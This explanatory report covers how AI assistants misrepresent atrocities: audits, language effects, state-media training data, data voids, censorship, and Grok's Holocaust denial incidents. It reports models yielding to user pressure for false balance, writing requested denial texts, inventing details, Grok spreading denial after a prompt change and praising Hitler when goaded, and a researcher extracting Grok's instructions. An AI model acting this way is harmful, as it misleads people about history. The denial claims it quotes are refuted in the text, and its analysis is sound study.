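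The instructions to the judges created further problems. The debate task asked for one paragraph in favour of a disputed claim and one against, but an answer passed only if it sided with the factual account overall. A model could do exactly what the user asked and still fail. The researchers also told the judges not to fail answers for overstating a death toll, so an answer that repeated Irving's inflated figures for Dresden could have passed.

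To check the AI judges, five graduate students in language technology assessed 30 answers, about one in 900 of the answers to neutral requests. The AI judges' verdict matched the students' majority verdict 86% of the time. The students often disagreed with one another, and no historian took part.

### Whether a requested falsehood is an error

The alarming failure rates above 80% measure something different from the rates for neutral requests. They come from a round in which the researchers had an AI model write requests in the voice of a person with strong ideological convictions, who might want a post defending a country against "false accusations".

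A teacher might ask a model for a speech defending Stalin's famine policy so that a class can criticise it. A model that writes the speech has made no mistake about the famine, and everyone in the class knows the speech was written for the exercise. The five models usually gave the factual account when asked neutrally, so in most cases they did not lack the information. On this view, the higher figures measure how readily a model follows instructions.

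The case for counting such texts as errors is that they can circulate without the request that produced them. Someone who finds the speech online sees a confident account and no sign that a user asked for it. The researchers' instructions also suggested phrases such as "Expose the truth" and "Debunk commonly accepted claims". A person who sincerely makes such a request already believes the false account, and a polished essay supporting it will leave them more convinced.

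The best test of whether a false text counts as an inaccuracy is whether the person asking would take it for a true account. By that test, the essay that confirms a false belief is an inaccuracy and the classroom speech is not, though someone could misuse the speech. Ortu and colleagues' requests include both kinds, so their figures don't measure how often models misled users who wanted the truth. Kryshtal's conversations are better evidence of this, because people who ask for a neutral analysis usually want a fair summary and have little reason to suspect that the answer treats a settled question as open.

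### The language of the question

Kryshtal and Ortu and colleagues tested models only in English, which may make the models look more accurate than they are. In November 2024, Ulloa and colleagues asked five models nine yes-or-no questions about each of four atrocities and had them justify their answers. They asked each question in English and in a second language: Ukrainian for the Holodomor, German for the Holocaust, French for Rwanda and Khmer for Cambodia. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral 8x22B, all long out of date. Of the 370 answers, 37 were wrong.

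| Atrocity | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 90 | 2 |
| Holocaust | 90 | 5 |
| Genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda | 90 | 10 |
| Cambodian Genocide, in English | 45 | 2 |
| Cambodian Genocide, in Khmer | 55 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that models are less reliable on less documented cases such as Cambodia. Their results are at least as strong evidence that the language used matters. In English, the models were wrong about Cambodia roughly as rarely as they were about the Holocaust, but in Khmer they were wrong a third of the time.

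Some of the Khmer answers had nothing to do with history. Mixtral answered one question with "Angkor Wat" and another with "Channel". Other answers repeated political myths. Llama, for example, blamed the genocide on the Vietnamese, who were among its victims. Ukrainian is also rare online, making up 0.44% of web content compared with 0.12% for Khmer, but the Ukrainian answers contained only one error.

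When the researchers repeated the test in March 2025, 96.2% of the yes-or-no answers were the same. Six of Mixtral's wrong answers in Khmer had become right.

Makhortykh and colleagues found much larger problems in September 2023, in an audit that is now mainly of historical interest. They asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat (since replaced by Copilot) and Google Bard (since replaced by Gemini) 74 questions about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and collected 666 answers. Even for the best combinations of chatbot and language, only about half of the answers fully matched the baseline. For Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, the share was around 30% or lower.

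More text in a language did not guarantee better answers. Bard did about as well in Ukrainian as in English, but far worse in Russian. It invented something in response to more than half of the questions, from wrong dates to quotations from witnesses who never existed. In one Ukrainian answer, it claimed that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected Nazi ideas.

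The same researchers counted moralising statements, such as calling an event a "dark chapter in history" or urging the reader to remember it. More than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian contained one, compared with 20 to 25% of Bing Chat's. The rate varied widely by language, even for the same events. Bing Chat moralised in over 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians, but in none of its English answers to the same questions. Bard moralised in more than 80% of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but only a quarter as often in Russian.

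Such remarks can mislead readers without making an answer false. A reader who gets a solemn lesson about one massacre and a bare paragraph about another may conclude that the second mattered less, even though the difference came from the language of the question.

More recent tests on related subjects suggest that the language of a question still affects the answer. Euronews (2026) reports that Policy Genome, a research project, asked chatbots about the Russia-Ukraine war and found that some languages were more likely than others to produce answers containing propaganda. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers differed predictably between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, and that they also varied when the researchers repeated an identical question, even with top-tier models.

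### When the baseline is wrong

A May 2025 preprint by Ulloa and colleagues wrongly lists "No" in its baseline as the expected answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia. This contradicts the Cambodian tribunal's finding, which the researchers themselves criticise models for overlooking.

The "No" is probably a misprint that did not affect the scoring. Five models answered the question in English, and the researchers found only two wrong answers across all nine English questions about Cambodia. If they had scored against "No", every correct "yes" would have counted as wrong, so at least three of the five models would have had to deny the genocide to keep the total that low. But the researchers suggest translating their baselines for use in more languages, and anyone who copied the printed table would copy the mistake. Ulloa and colleagues published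 a peer-reviewed version in the journal *AI & Society* in November 2025, with the same main conclusions.

Several other baselines are debatable. The researchers asked whether the estimate of about 80,000 deaths at Majdanek was exaggerated, and expected "No". Gemini answered in German that it was slightly too high because the exact figure was 78,000, which is Tomasz Kranz's estimate. This answer counted as wrong, as did one in which Llama objected to dating the murder of Europe's Jews to 1930–1950 instead of 1933–1945.

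The baseline also gives an unqualified "No" to the question of whether Tutsis committed genocide against Hutus in Zaire, although no court has decided it. Llama's answers in English and French described the matter as debated. The researchers call these two answers "not inaccurate" but include them in the ten errors on Rwanda. At least four of the 37 answers marked wrong were therefore defensible.

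A yes-or-no baseline can also reward overconfidence. Historians still disagree about Stalin's intent in the Holodomor, but the expected answer to whether "genocide" accurately describes it was "Yes", and all ten answers matched. The researchers examined the justifications only for answers they had scored as wrong, so they would have missed any misleading reasons given for correct answers.

Ortu and colleagues compared longer texts, which leave room for nuance. But they wrote the 500 pairs of accounts without professional historians and relied mostly on English-language or Western sources. One of the few examples they print is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", though its factual account dates the launch to 1968. They have released all the accounts so that others can inspect and contest them.

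### Well-known and little-known atrocities

Assistants generally do better on events that historians and courts have documented thoroughly. Seven countries account for 421 of the 500 events in Ortu and colleagues' audit, enough for a rough comparison.

| Country | Events | Failures on neutral requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 50 | 38.4% |
| North Korea | 40 | 22.1% |
| Philippines | 30 | 19.9% |
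| China | 100 | 17.8% |
| Japan | 50 | 15.6% |
| Russia / Soviet Union | 76 | 12.2% |
| Germany | 75 | 11.4% |

Results for the other countries are each based on five events or fewer. Iran has the highest rate of any country, 52.7%, but that figure comes from a single event.

The failure rate for Guinea is more than three times the rate for Germany. The models' training data probably contained less about Guinea, but the reference accounts may also be weaker, as the conflicting dates suggest. The events also differ in kind, because the dataset covers propaganda and censorship as well as killings.

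Makhortykh and colleagues found a similar gap within one country. In English, Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust in Ukraine correctly, and the chatbots usually did well on the massacre at Babyn Yar. They did worse on the 1941 pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar that year. They were least accurate about atrocities against Ukrainians, and ChatGPT gave no fully correct answer about these in Ukrainian.

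Assistants can get details wrong even about a famous genocide when few people write about those details. In Ulloa and colleagues' audit, all the models described the killing of the Tutsi as genocide, but most wrongly stated that the Rwandan tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. Only ChatGPT in English and Claude in French got this right.

Kryshtal's results seem to contradict the pattern, since the wars with the most coverage had the worst scores. They fit the pattern if a settled record improves accuracy more than publicity does. Courts and historians have worked on Rwanda for three decades, while accounts of Gaza and Ukraine still conflict. Ortu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low failure rates on the Holocaust and Stalin's purges. Neither audit tested this explanation. Another possibility is that while a war continues, it is harder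 for a judge to tell false balance from a fair account of a real dispute.

The audits leave little doubt that asking about a particular massacre in a language with little text online is riskier than asking a general question about the Holocaust in English. The size of the difference with current models is unknown. Makhortykh and colleagues point out that the risk falls on people in the region where the killings in Ukraine happened, because they are the most likely to ask about them and they ask in Ukrainian or Russian.

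## How false accounts get into an assistant's answers

False accounts of atrocities get into an assistant's answers in six ways. The training data may contain too little about the event, or too much text that a government has scripted. A web search may return propaganda because nothing better is online. The user may build a false claim into the question, the developer may restrict what the assistant can say, and the model's output may include invented details where information is missing. Several of these problems can affect the same answer, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

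### Too little text about the event

During training, each passage that mentions a fact slightly adjusts the model's parameters, so a fact that appears thousands of times leaves a much stronger pattern than one that appears five times. The patterns also overlap and interfere with one another, because a model has to store far more facts than it has separate dimensions. When a faint pattern gets lost, the model tends to produce details from the stronger patterns near it. It may give an obscure massacre the date or death toll of a famous one.

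Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this effect with academic references, which are easy to check. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and compared each reference with library databases. For 16 of the models, a short formula predicted the quality of the references on a scale from 0 to 1:

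quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. S is the number of academic works on the topic, a proxy for how much the training data contained about it. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to their results, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. In a straight-line fit, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama models.

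If the same relationship holds for massacres, going from ten documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so a small archive could make a real difference by putting its holdings online. The gain would be smaller for events with very few documents, though, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that learning such facts often takes disproportionately large amounts of data. Larger models are the remedy with the best evidence.

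### Text that a government has scripted

A government that controls its country's media can publish huge amounts of free text in consistent wording while suppressing rival accounts. Training data in that country's language then contains many copies of the official version and little criticism of it. In a July 2026 *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in six linked studies.

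Researchers compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the official text. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned China's leaders or political institutions, the proportion was as high as 24%.

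AI companies do not disclose what they train on, so the researchers looked for traces of the official text in the models. They took 20-word phrases typical of that text and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The next study tested whether training on scripted news changes a model's answers. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and a random sample of Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model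 answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had trained on such text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which language had been used for each. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. They showed no preference on other questions. Answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party differed between the languages in the same way.

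Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They posed about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. This is a correlation, and the models were already out of date when the study appeared. The researchers report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held when they reran the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5 for 38 countries.

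The six studies measured how favourable answers were to governments, not whether accounts of atrocities were true. But a government that denies a crime has a strong motive to dictate how the media cover it, and answers in the languages of several affected countries are vulnerable to such coverage. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training models.

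| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from outlets under state control |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 5.1% | 99.9% |

"State media" in these figures includes public broadcasters, and the researchers' source now classes US-funded outlets such as Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, so the Uyghur figure does not measure Chinese propaganda. The counts also cover only the outlets' own websites, so they miss copies elsewhere. In the Chinese data, 12% of the documents that matched official text came from a known government or news site, and the rest came from other sites that had copied the wording.

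That copying limits the most obvious remedy, filtering the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses opposing views on them. Filtering by topic should catch copies that a list of banned websites would miss. Testing whether it improves answers would require training the same model with and without the filter. The Llama experiment shows only that adding official text shifts the answers.

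Independent media could also let AI companies use more of their work, but many are restricting access instead. Among English-language state media pages in FineWeb, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers, mostly independent ones, that blocked web crawlers. State media as a whole remained below 1% of English pages.

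### A search that finds only propaganda

Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a "data void". If only state-aligned sites have written about an alleged massacre, every passage a web search returns will support their version, and the model may summarise that version faithfully.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of the answers repeated the claim. Among those, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of cases and flagged or contradicted it in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% and flagged or contradicted it in 60%.

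One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. A reader could draw the right conclusion from that answer, even though it counts among the 70%.

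GDI chose its questions because they lacked reliable coverage, so its results describe a bad case rather than everyday use. NPR, the American broadcaster, and the monitoring company NewsGuard ran a test with 15 false stories that NewsGuard had already investigated. Huo reports that six popular chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines did. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. The two experiments scored answers differently, but the gap between their results is what one would expect if reliable coverage matters a great deal.

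Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots would pass on news from outlets under EU sanctions when a user asked for it by name. *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026) reports that three of the six chatbots produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that stated that the outlets were under sanctions. Sanctioned content can therefore still reach users through chatbots, but the test does not show that people who ask an ordinary question get Russian propaganda, since these users had requested it.

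Researchers disagree about how much deliberate flooding of the web adds to the problem. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Some researchers suspect that the material is really meant for AI systems, and call the tactic "LLM grooming". Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), conclude instead that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information.

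The evidence favours the second explanation, though both could be true, because a propagandist can look for gaps and fill them. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them, which is hard to reconcile with a special weakness in AI. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. However, Claude drew on state-aligned sources more often when it failed in the NPR test than when it succeeded.

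The dispute matters because each diagnosis leads to a different remedy. If flooding is the main problem, developers should block the sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim without the list and 13 did with it, a difference too small to be meaningful in so few answers. If gaps are the main problem, someone has to publish reliable pages. The corrected answers that followed Full Fact's fact checks support this. For a little-known massacre, the equivalent of a fact check is a well-sourced page in the local language.

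### A false claim inside the question

People who compare replies for a model's training often prefer the one that agrees with them. If the training rewards agreement, the model becomes more likely to accept the false premise in a question such as "Why did the survivors invent the massacre?", even if it has the correct information.

Kryshtal found that user pressure was the main trigger of failure across all the models audited. GPT-4o-mini passed most of the same scenarios when the user did not press for balance, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of its failures under pressure. But Kryshtal did not compare models before and after approval training, so the audit does not show what causes them to give in to pressure.

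Assistants don't accept every false premise. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot corrected the false premise. A plain falsehood that fact-checkers have already debunked may be easier to resist than a polite, reasonable-sounding request for neutrality.

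Kryshtal tried having three models reason before answering, and this clearly helped only one of them. Users can help by asking "Did this happen?" instead of "Why did this happen?" Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer. He finds that the second answer is usually better, though he bases this on experience rather than a controlled test.

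### Instructions, filters and censorship laws

Developers can change an assistant's account of history without changing what the model has learned. They may add written instructions, train the model to avoid a subject, or install a filter, which is separate software that blocks a question or a draft reply.

Even well-meant adjustments to an assistant can make it misrepresent the past. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people after users shared historically inaccurate ones, including pictures of people of colour as German soldiers. Google said the tool sometimes overcompensated for diversity. xAI has also acknowledged that a change to its software steered Grok towards a particular political topic.

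Chinese law also affects assistants' answers. Since August 2023, it has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The authorities censor discussion of the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and of the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes how this kind of control reappears in language models' safeguards. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declined to answer journalists' questions about Tiananmen.

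When an assistant refuses to answer, users can at least see that something is missing, but they get no such warning when it repeats the official position in a neutral tone. Tests that count only refusals will not detect these answers.

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can run the models without the company's filters. Removing the filters does not undo refusals or official phrasing that a model learned in training. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 and reported that this version would discuss subjects that China censors. This suggests that retraining can work, but Perplexity was assessing its own product, and R1 is now an old model.

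Western companies also block answers. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced false summaries in Bing, the search engine stopped generating summaries for them. This prevents a known error, but rewording the question may still produce it. If companies published their rules for answers, outsiders could more easily spot deliberate restrictions. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, which calls for evidence-based information from reliable sources, but the model may not always follow them.

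### Invented details

A language model generates a likely next word whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Accounts of massacres usually include a date, a place, a death toll and perhaps a survivor's words. A model that has learned little about a particular massacre can still produce plausible versions of these details.

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, another version of their audit, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. That year a tank of nuclear waste exploded and spread radiation across the Urals, and the authorities concealed it. The model instead invented a disaster in which a dam burst on 24 August 1957 and killed hundreds of people on the "Nyadverka River". The exact date and the name of the river made the account look as if someone had checked it.

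Smith and colleagues' experiment shows that chance is not the only cause of false references. They set most models to choose the likeliest word every time instead of picking partly at random, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, still scored only 0.054 out of 1 for reference accuracy. The models also supplied almost every reference requested, 8,913 of 9,120, although some of the topics had only a few dozen real publications. This was partly due to the instructions, which required ten references and forbade commentary.

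Makhortykh and colleagues found invented witnesses in Google Bard's answers about wartime Ukraine. They suggest that assistants should decline to answer when they lack enough information, but they did not test this. But an assistant would have to detect when it lacks that information, and a cautious setting might stop it from answering questions about the atrocities that are hardest to read about elsewhere.

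Web search gives the model real passages to work from but does not eliminate the problem. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications. The others lacked a citation, so a reader could not tell them apart from the fabrications.

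### One massacre in two languages

In 1941 Jews were among the victims of a massacre in Liubar, a small town in Ukraine. Suppose two people ask an assistant, one in English and the other in Russian, who the victims were, who killed them and how many died.

In answering the two questions, a model relies on weak patterns that differ by language. English-language text about Liubar probably comes largely from Holocaust research, which identifies the victims as Jews. Soviet accounts of such massacres often called the dead "peaceful Soviet citizens", and a model that has learned this phrase may not say in Russian that the victims were killed because they were Jews, which would distort the crime even if every sentence in the answer were true.

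The answers may differ further over who was responsible. A search in Russian is likely to return pages from Russia, where the government uses the history of wartime collaboration to discredit Ukraine, so the answer could exaggerate the role of local collaborators. An answer could also understate their role, as Bard did in 2023 with the false claim that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom.

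Without a reliable source for a death toll, a model may give a different number in each language. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel found such differences with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They asked it in Hebrew and Arabic about deaths in 50 airstrikes, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the estimates were 34% higher on average in Arabic.

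English is not always the safer choice. In Makhortykh and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT and Bing Chat did relatively well in Russian on massacres of Poles, possibly because their training data included better Russian documents on the subject. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* found near-perfect agreement across languages on the Holocaust in Romania, where historians have a strong consensus, but sharp differences on questions tied to national identity. Liubar is at a disadvantage because few people have written about it.

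An assistant could search in several languages and combine the results. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach with four older models and questions about disputed territories. When the models drew on state media from every country with a claim, their answers in different languages agreed more often than when each language drew on one country's media. But their English answers matched Wikipedia less often, so the added consistency did not make the answers more accurate.

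## Denial, and whether assistants spread it

AI assistants rarely deny an atrocity when a user asks an ordinary question about it, but they do so more readily when a user asks them to, and a few chatbots are designed for denial. The best-known cases involve Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. In May 2025 Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and that November it posted that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection.

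### Volunteered, requested and built-in denial

An assistant volunteers denial if it disputes the established facts when answering a neutral question, such as how many people died at Auschwitz. The user may not recognise the answer as denial.

Denial is a different problem when the user asks for it, for example by requesting a script arguing that a massacre was a hoax. Ortu and colleagues found that models usually comply with such requests.

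Some developers build denial into their chatbots. *WIRED* reported in February 2024 that Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had instructed its chatbot Arya to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated". Even a neutral question to such a chatbot can produce denial. Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) describes an "alternative" chatbot that conservative influencers use to spread disinformation, and the headline of the Hungarian version mentions Holocaust denial. Reporting a false answer to the developer can help when an assistant has malfunctioned, but is unlikely to help when the developer wanted that answer.

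### Grok and the six million

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one with a picture of a dog. The next day a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025), Grok cited historical records for a figure of around six million, then expressed scepticism because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same reply, Grok called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide.

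This was closer to distortion than to Holocaust denial, though headlines called it denial. Grok accepted that the genocide had happened and did not propose a lower figure, but it treated a well-supported number as suspect. Later replies still mentioned "academic debate on exact figures". That is true in a narrow sense, since Raul Hilberg estimated 5.1 million deaths and other historians about six million. They differ over how to count people in incomplete records, which does not support the idea that someone inflated the total for political reasons.

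xAI's explanation covered only part of what had happened. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the written instructions that guide its replies. Someone had made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change to them and monitor its answers around the clock. It did not mention the Holocaust.

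Grok itself produced the claim that the same change had caused the doubt about the six million, citing a "programming error" and a rogue employee. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable access to the causes of its earlier answers and may be repeating what people are posting about it.

News reports disagree about whether xAI confirmed that the prompt change caused Grok's Holocaust answer. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had not clarified this, while *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed the answer to the change. The first account fits xAI's statement better.

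The link is still plausible. The researcher Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to reproduce what it presented as its instructions to accept the "white genocide" narrative and to remain sceptical of mainstream accounts that dismissed it. A model could easily extend that scepticism to other mainstream accounts. The timing also fits, because by the Sunday after the incident Grok was again giving the figure of six million and calling the evidence for it extensive.

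Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check only one cause of such failures. The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Further training or a filter could produce the same effect without a change to the prompt.

Grok failed in another way that July, after xAI added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that a user then asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts also goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI removed the instruction within days. IHRA lists praising the genocide as a form of distortion, though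 it is not denial.

### The Auschwitz post

On 17 November 2025, Grok replied to a user in French, falsely claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus and that their ventilation suited this purpose better than mass executions. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a statement by the French rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme, quotes a further false claim that the cyanide residues in the rooms were tiny, consistent with decontamination but not with repeated killings.

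This was denial under IHRA's definition, which covers casting doubt on gas chambers as a method of murder. AFP's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still online on Wednesday evening and had a million views. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but a million views in two days is still more exposure than most history books get in that time.

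Corbet (2026), in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse*, reports that Grok wrote in later posts that its reply was wrong and had been deleted, and pointed to evidence that the SS had used Zyklon B to kill more than a million people at Auschwitz. In an apology quoted by The JC, it listed Nazi records, eyewitness accounts and forensic traces. The list was broadly right, but readers had no better reason to trust it than the denial, because both came from the same chatbot without documents to check. It is also unclear how many people who saw the first post saw the correction.

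The cause of the post is unknown. X and xAI did not immediately respond to The Independent, which found that Grok's answers about Auschwitz were accurate again that week. LDH and SOS Racisme blamed X's algorithms and lack of moderation. They may be right that X exposes Grok to a lot of hateful material, but they gave no technical evidence that this caused the post.

### The evidence that the rooms were gas chambers

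Grok's post built on the fact that the SS used Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide, to kill lice in clothing and barracks at Auschwitz. But the camp had separate delousing chambers for clothing, and the SS's own documents show that it adapted rooms in the crematoria for killing people.

In December 1942 an architect at the Auschwitz construction office redrew the basement of Crematorium II, removing the corpse chute and adding a staircase. A morgue could receive corpses by chute, but people walking in would need stairs. On 29 January 1943 the head of the office, Karl Bischoff, referred in a letter to the building's "gassing cellar". That March he ordered a gas-tight door with a double-glass peephole for the equivalent room in Crematorium III. A room used only to delouse clothes would not need a peephole.

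The argument about ventilation proves nothing, because anyone who fills a room with cyanide has to clear the air before people can enter safely, whether they are collecting clothes or bodies.

The argument about cyanide goes back to Fred Leuchter, an American who sold execution equipment. In 1988 the defence team of Ernst Zündel, a publisher on trial in Canada for spreading Holocaust denial, sent Leuchter to take samples from Auschwitz. The ruins of the gas chambers contained far less cyanide than a delousing chamber did. Leuchter treated this as evidence against the killings, but the difference is to be expected, because lice survive concentrations that kill people within minutes, so delousing required more gas for many hours. The SS also blew up the main crematoria before it fled, and rain had been washing the ruins for more than forty years.

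Scientists at the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków published a better test in 1994. They found cyanide compounds in the ruins of the gas chambers but none in samples from prisoners' living quarters, which the SS had fumigated with Zyklon B at least once. This comparison refutes the claim in Grok's post that ordinary decontamination explains the traces.

Both perpetrators and prisoners described the killings. Rudolf Höss, the commandant, did so after the war. Henryk Tauber, a prisoner whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria, testified to Polish investigators in May 1945, and his description closely matches the building plans. Zalmen Gradowski, who did the same forced labour and did not survive, buried his notes in the grounds, where searchers later found them.

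The deportation figures support the same conclusion. The Germans deported at least 1.3 million people to Auschwitz but registered only about 400,000 as prisoners there. Disinfection cannot explain why most of the other 900,000 were never seen again. Mr Justice Gray heard versions of Grok's arguments from David Irving in 2000 and concluded that no fair-minded historian would seriously doubt that the gas chambers had killed hundreds of thousands of Jews.

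### French denial law and the case against X

France outlawed Holocaust denial in 1990 through the Gayssot Act, which amended the country's press law. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. In 2017 Parliament extended the offence to denying, or outrageously minimising, other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes for which a French or international court has convicted someone. The extension can therefore apply to denial of the genocide at Srebrenica, but not of the Armenian genocide, for which no such court has convicted anyone. In the United States, the constitution protects denial of any of these crimes as free speech.

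The French offence concerns statements made in public. Grok's post met that condition because anyone on X could see it, but the same words in a private chat with an assistant might not. Most conversations with assistants are private, so the offence may not cover them.

It is harder to say who committed the offence. A chatbot cannot stand trial, so a court would have to decide whether a company or its executives are responsible for a statement that no human wrote or approved. X can argue that nobody there intended to deny anything. Prosecutors can answer that the company built the product, wrote its instructions, published its replies under an official account and had seen it fail in May and July. Platforms often avoid liability for users' posts by arguing that they only host them, but that defence looks weaker for text that the company's own software produced.

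The criminal inquiry began in January 2025, after a member of parliament and a cybersecurity official complained about X's recommendation algorithm. Prosecutors added Grok's Holocaust post in November and told AFP they would analyse how the AI works. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the later steps. On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X denied any wrongdoing and called the allegations baseless. Musk did not appear, as Turki reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (2026), and neither did Yaccarino.

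On 6 May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges. Its statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine groups of suspected offences, most involving personal data, manipulation of computer systems and sexual images. The last is contesting crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. This wording treats the chatbot as a tool rather than the author of the denial, but leaves open who was using it.

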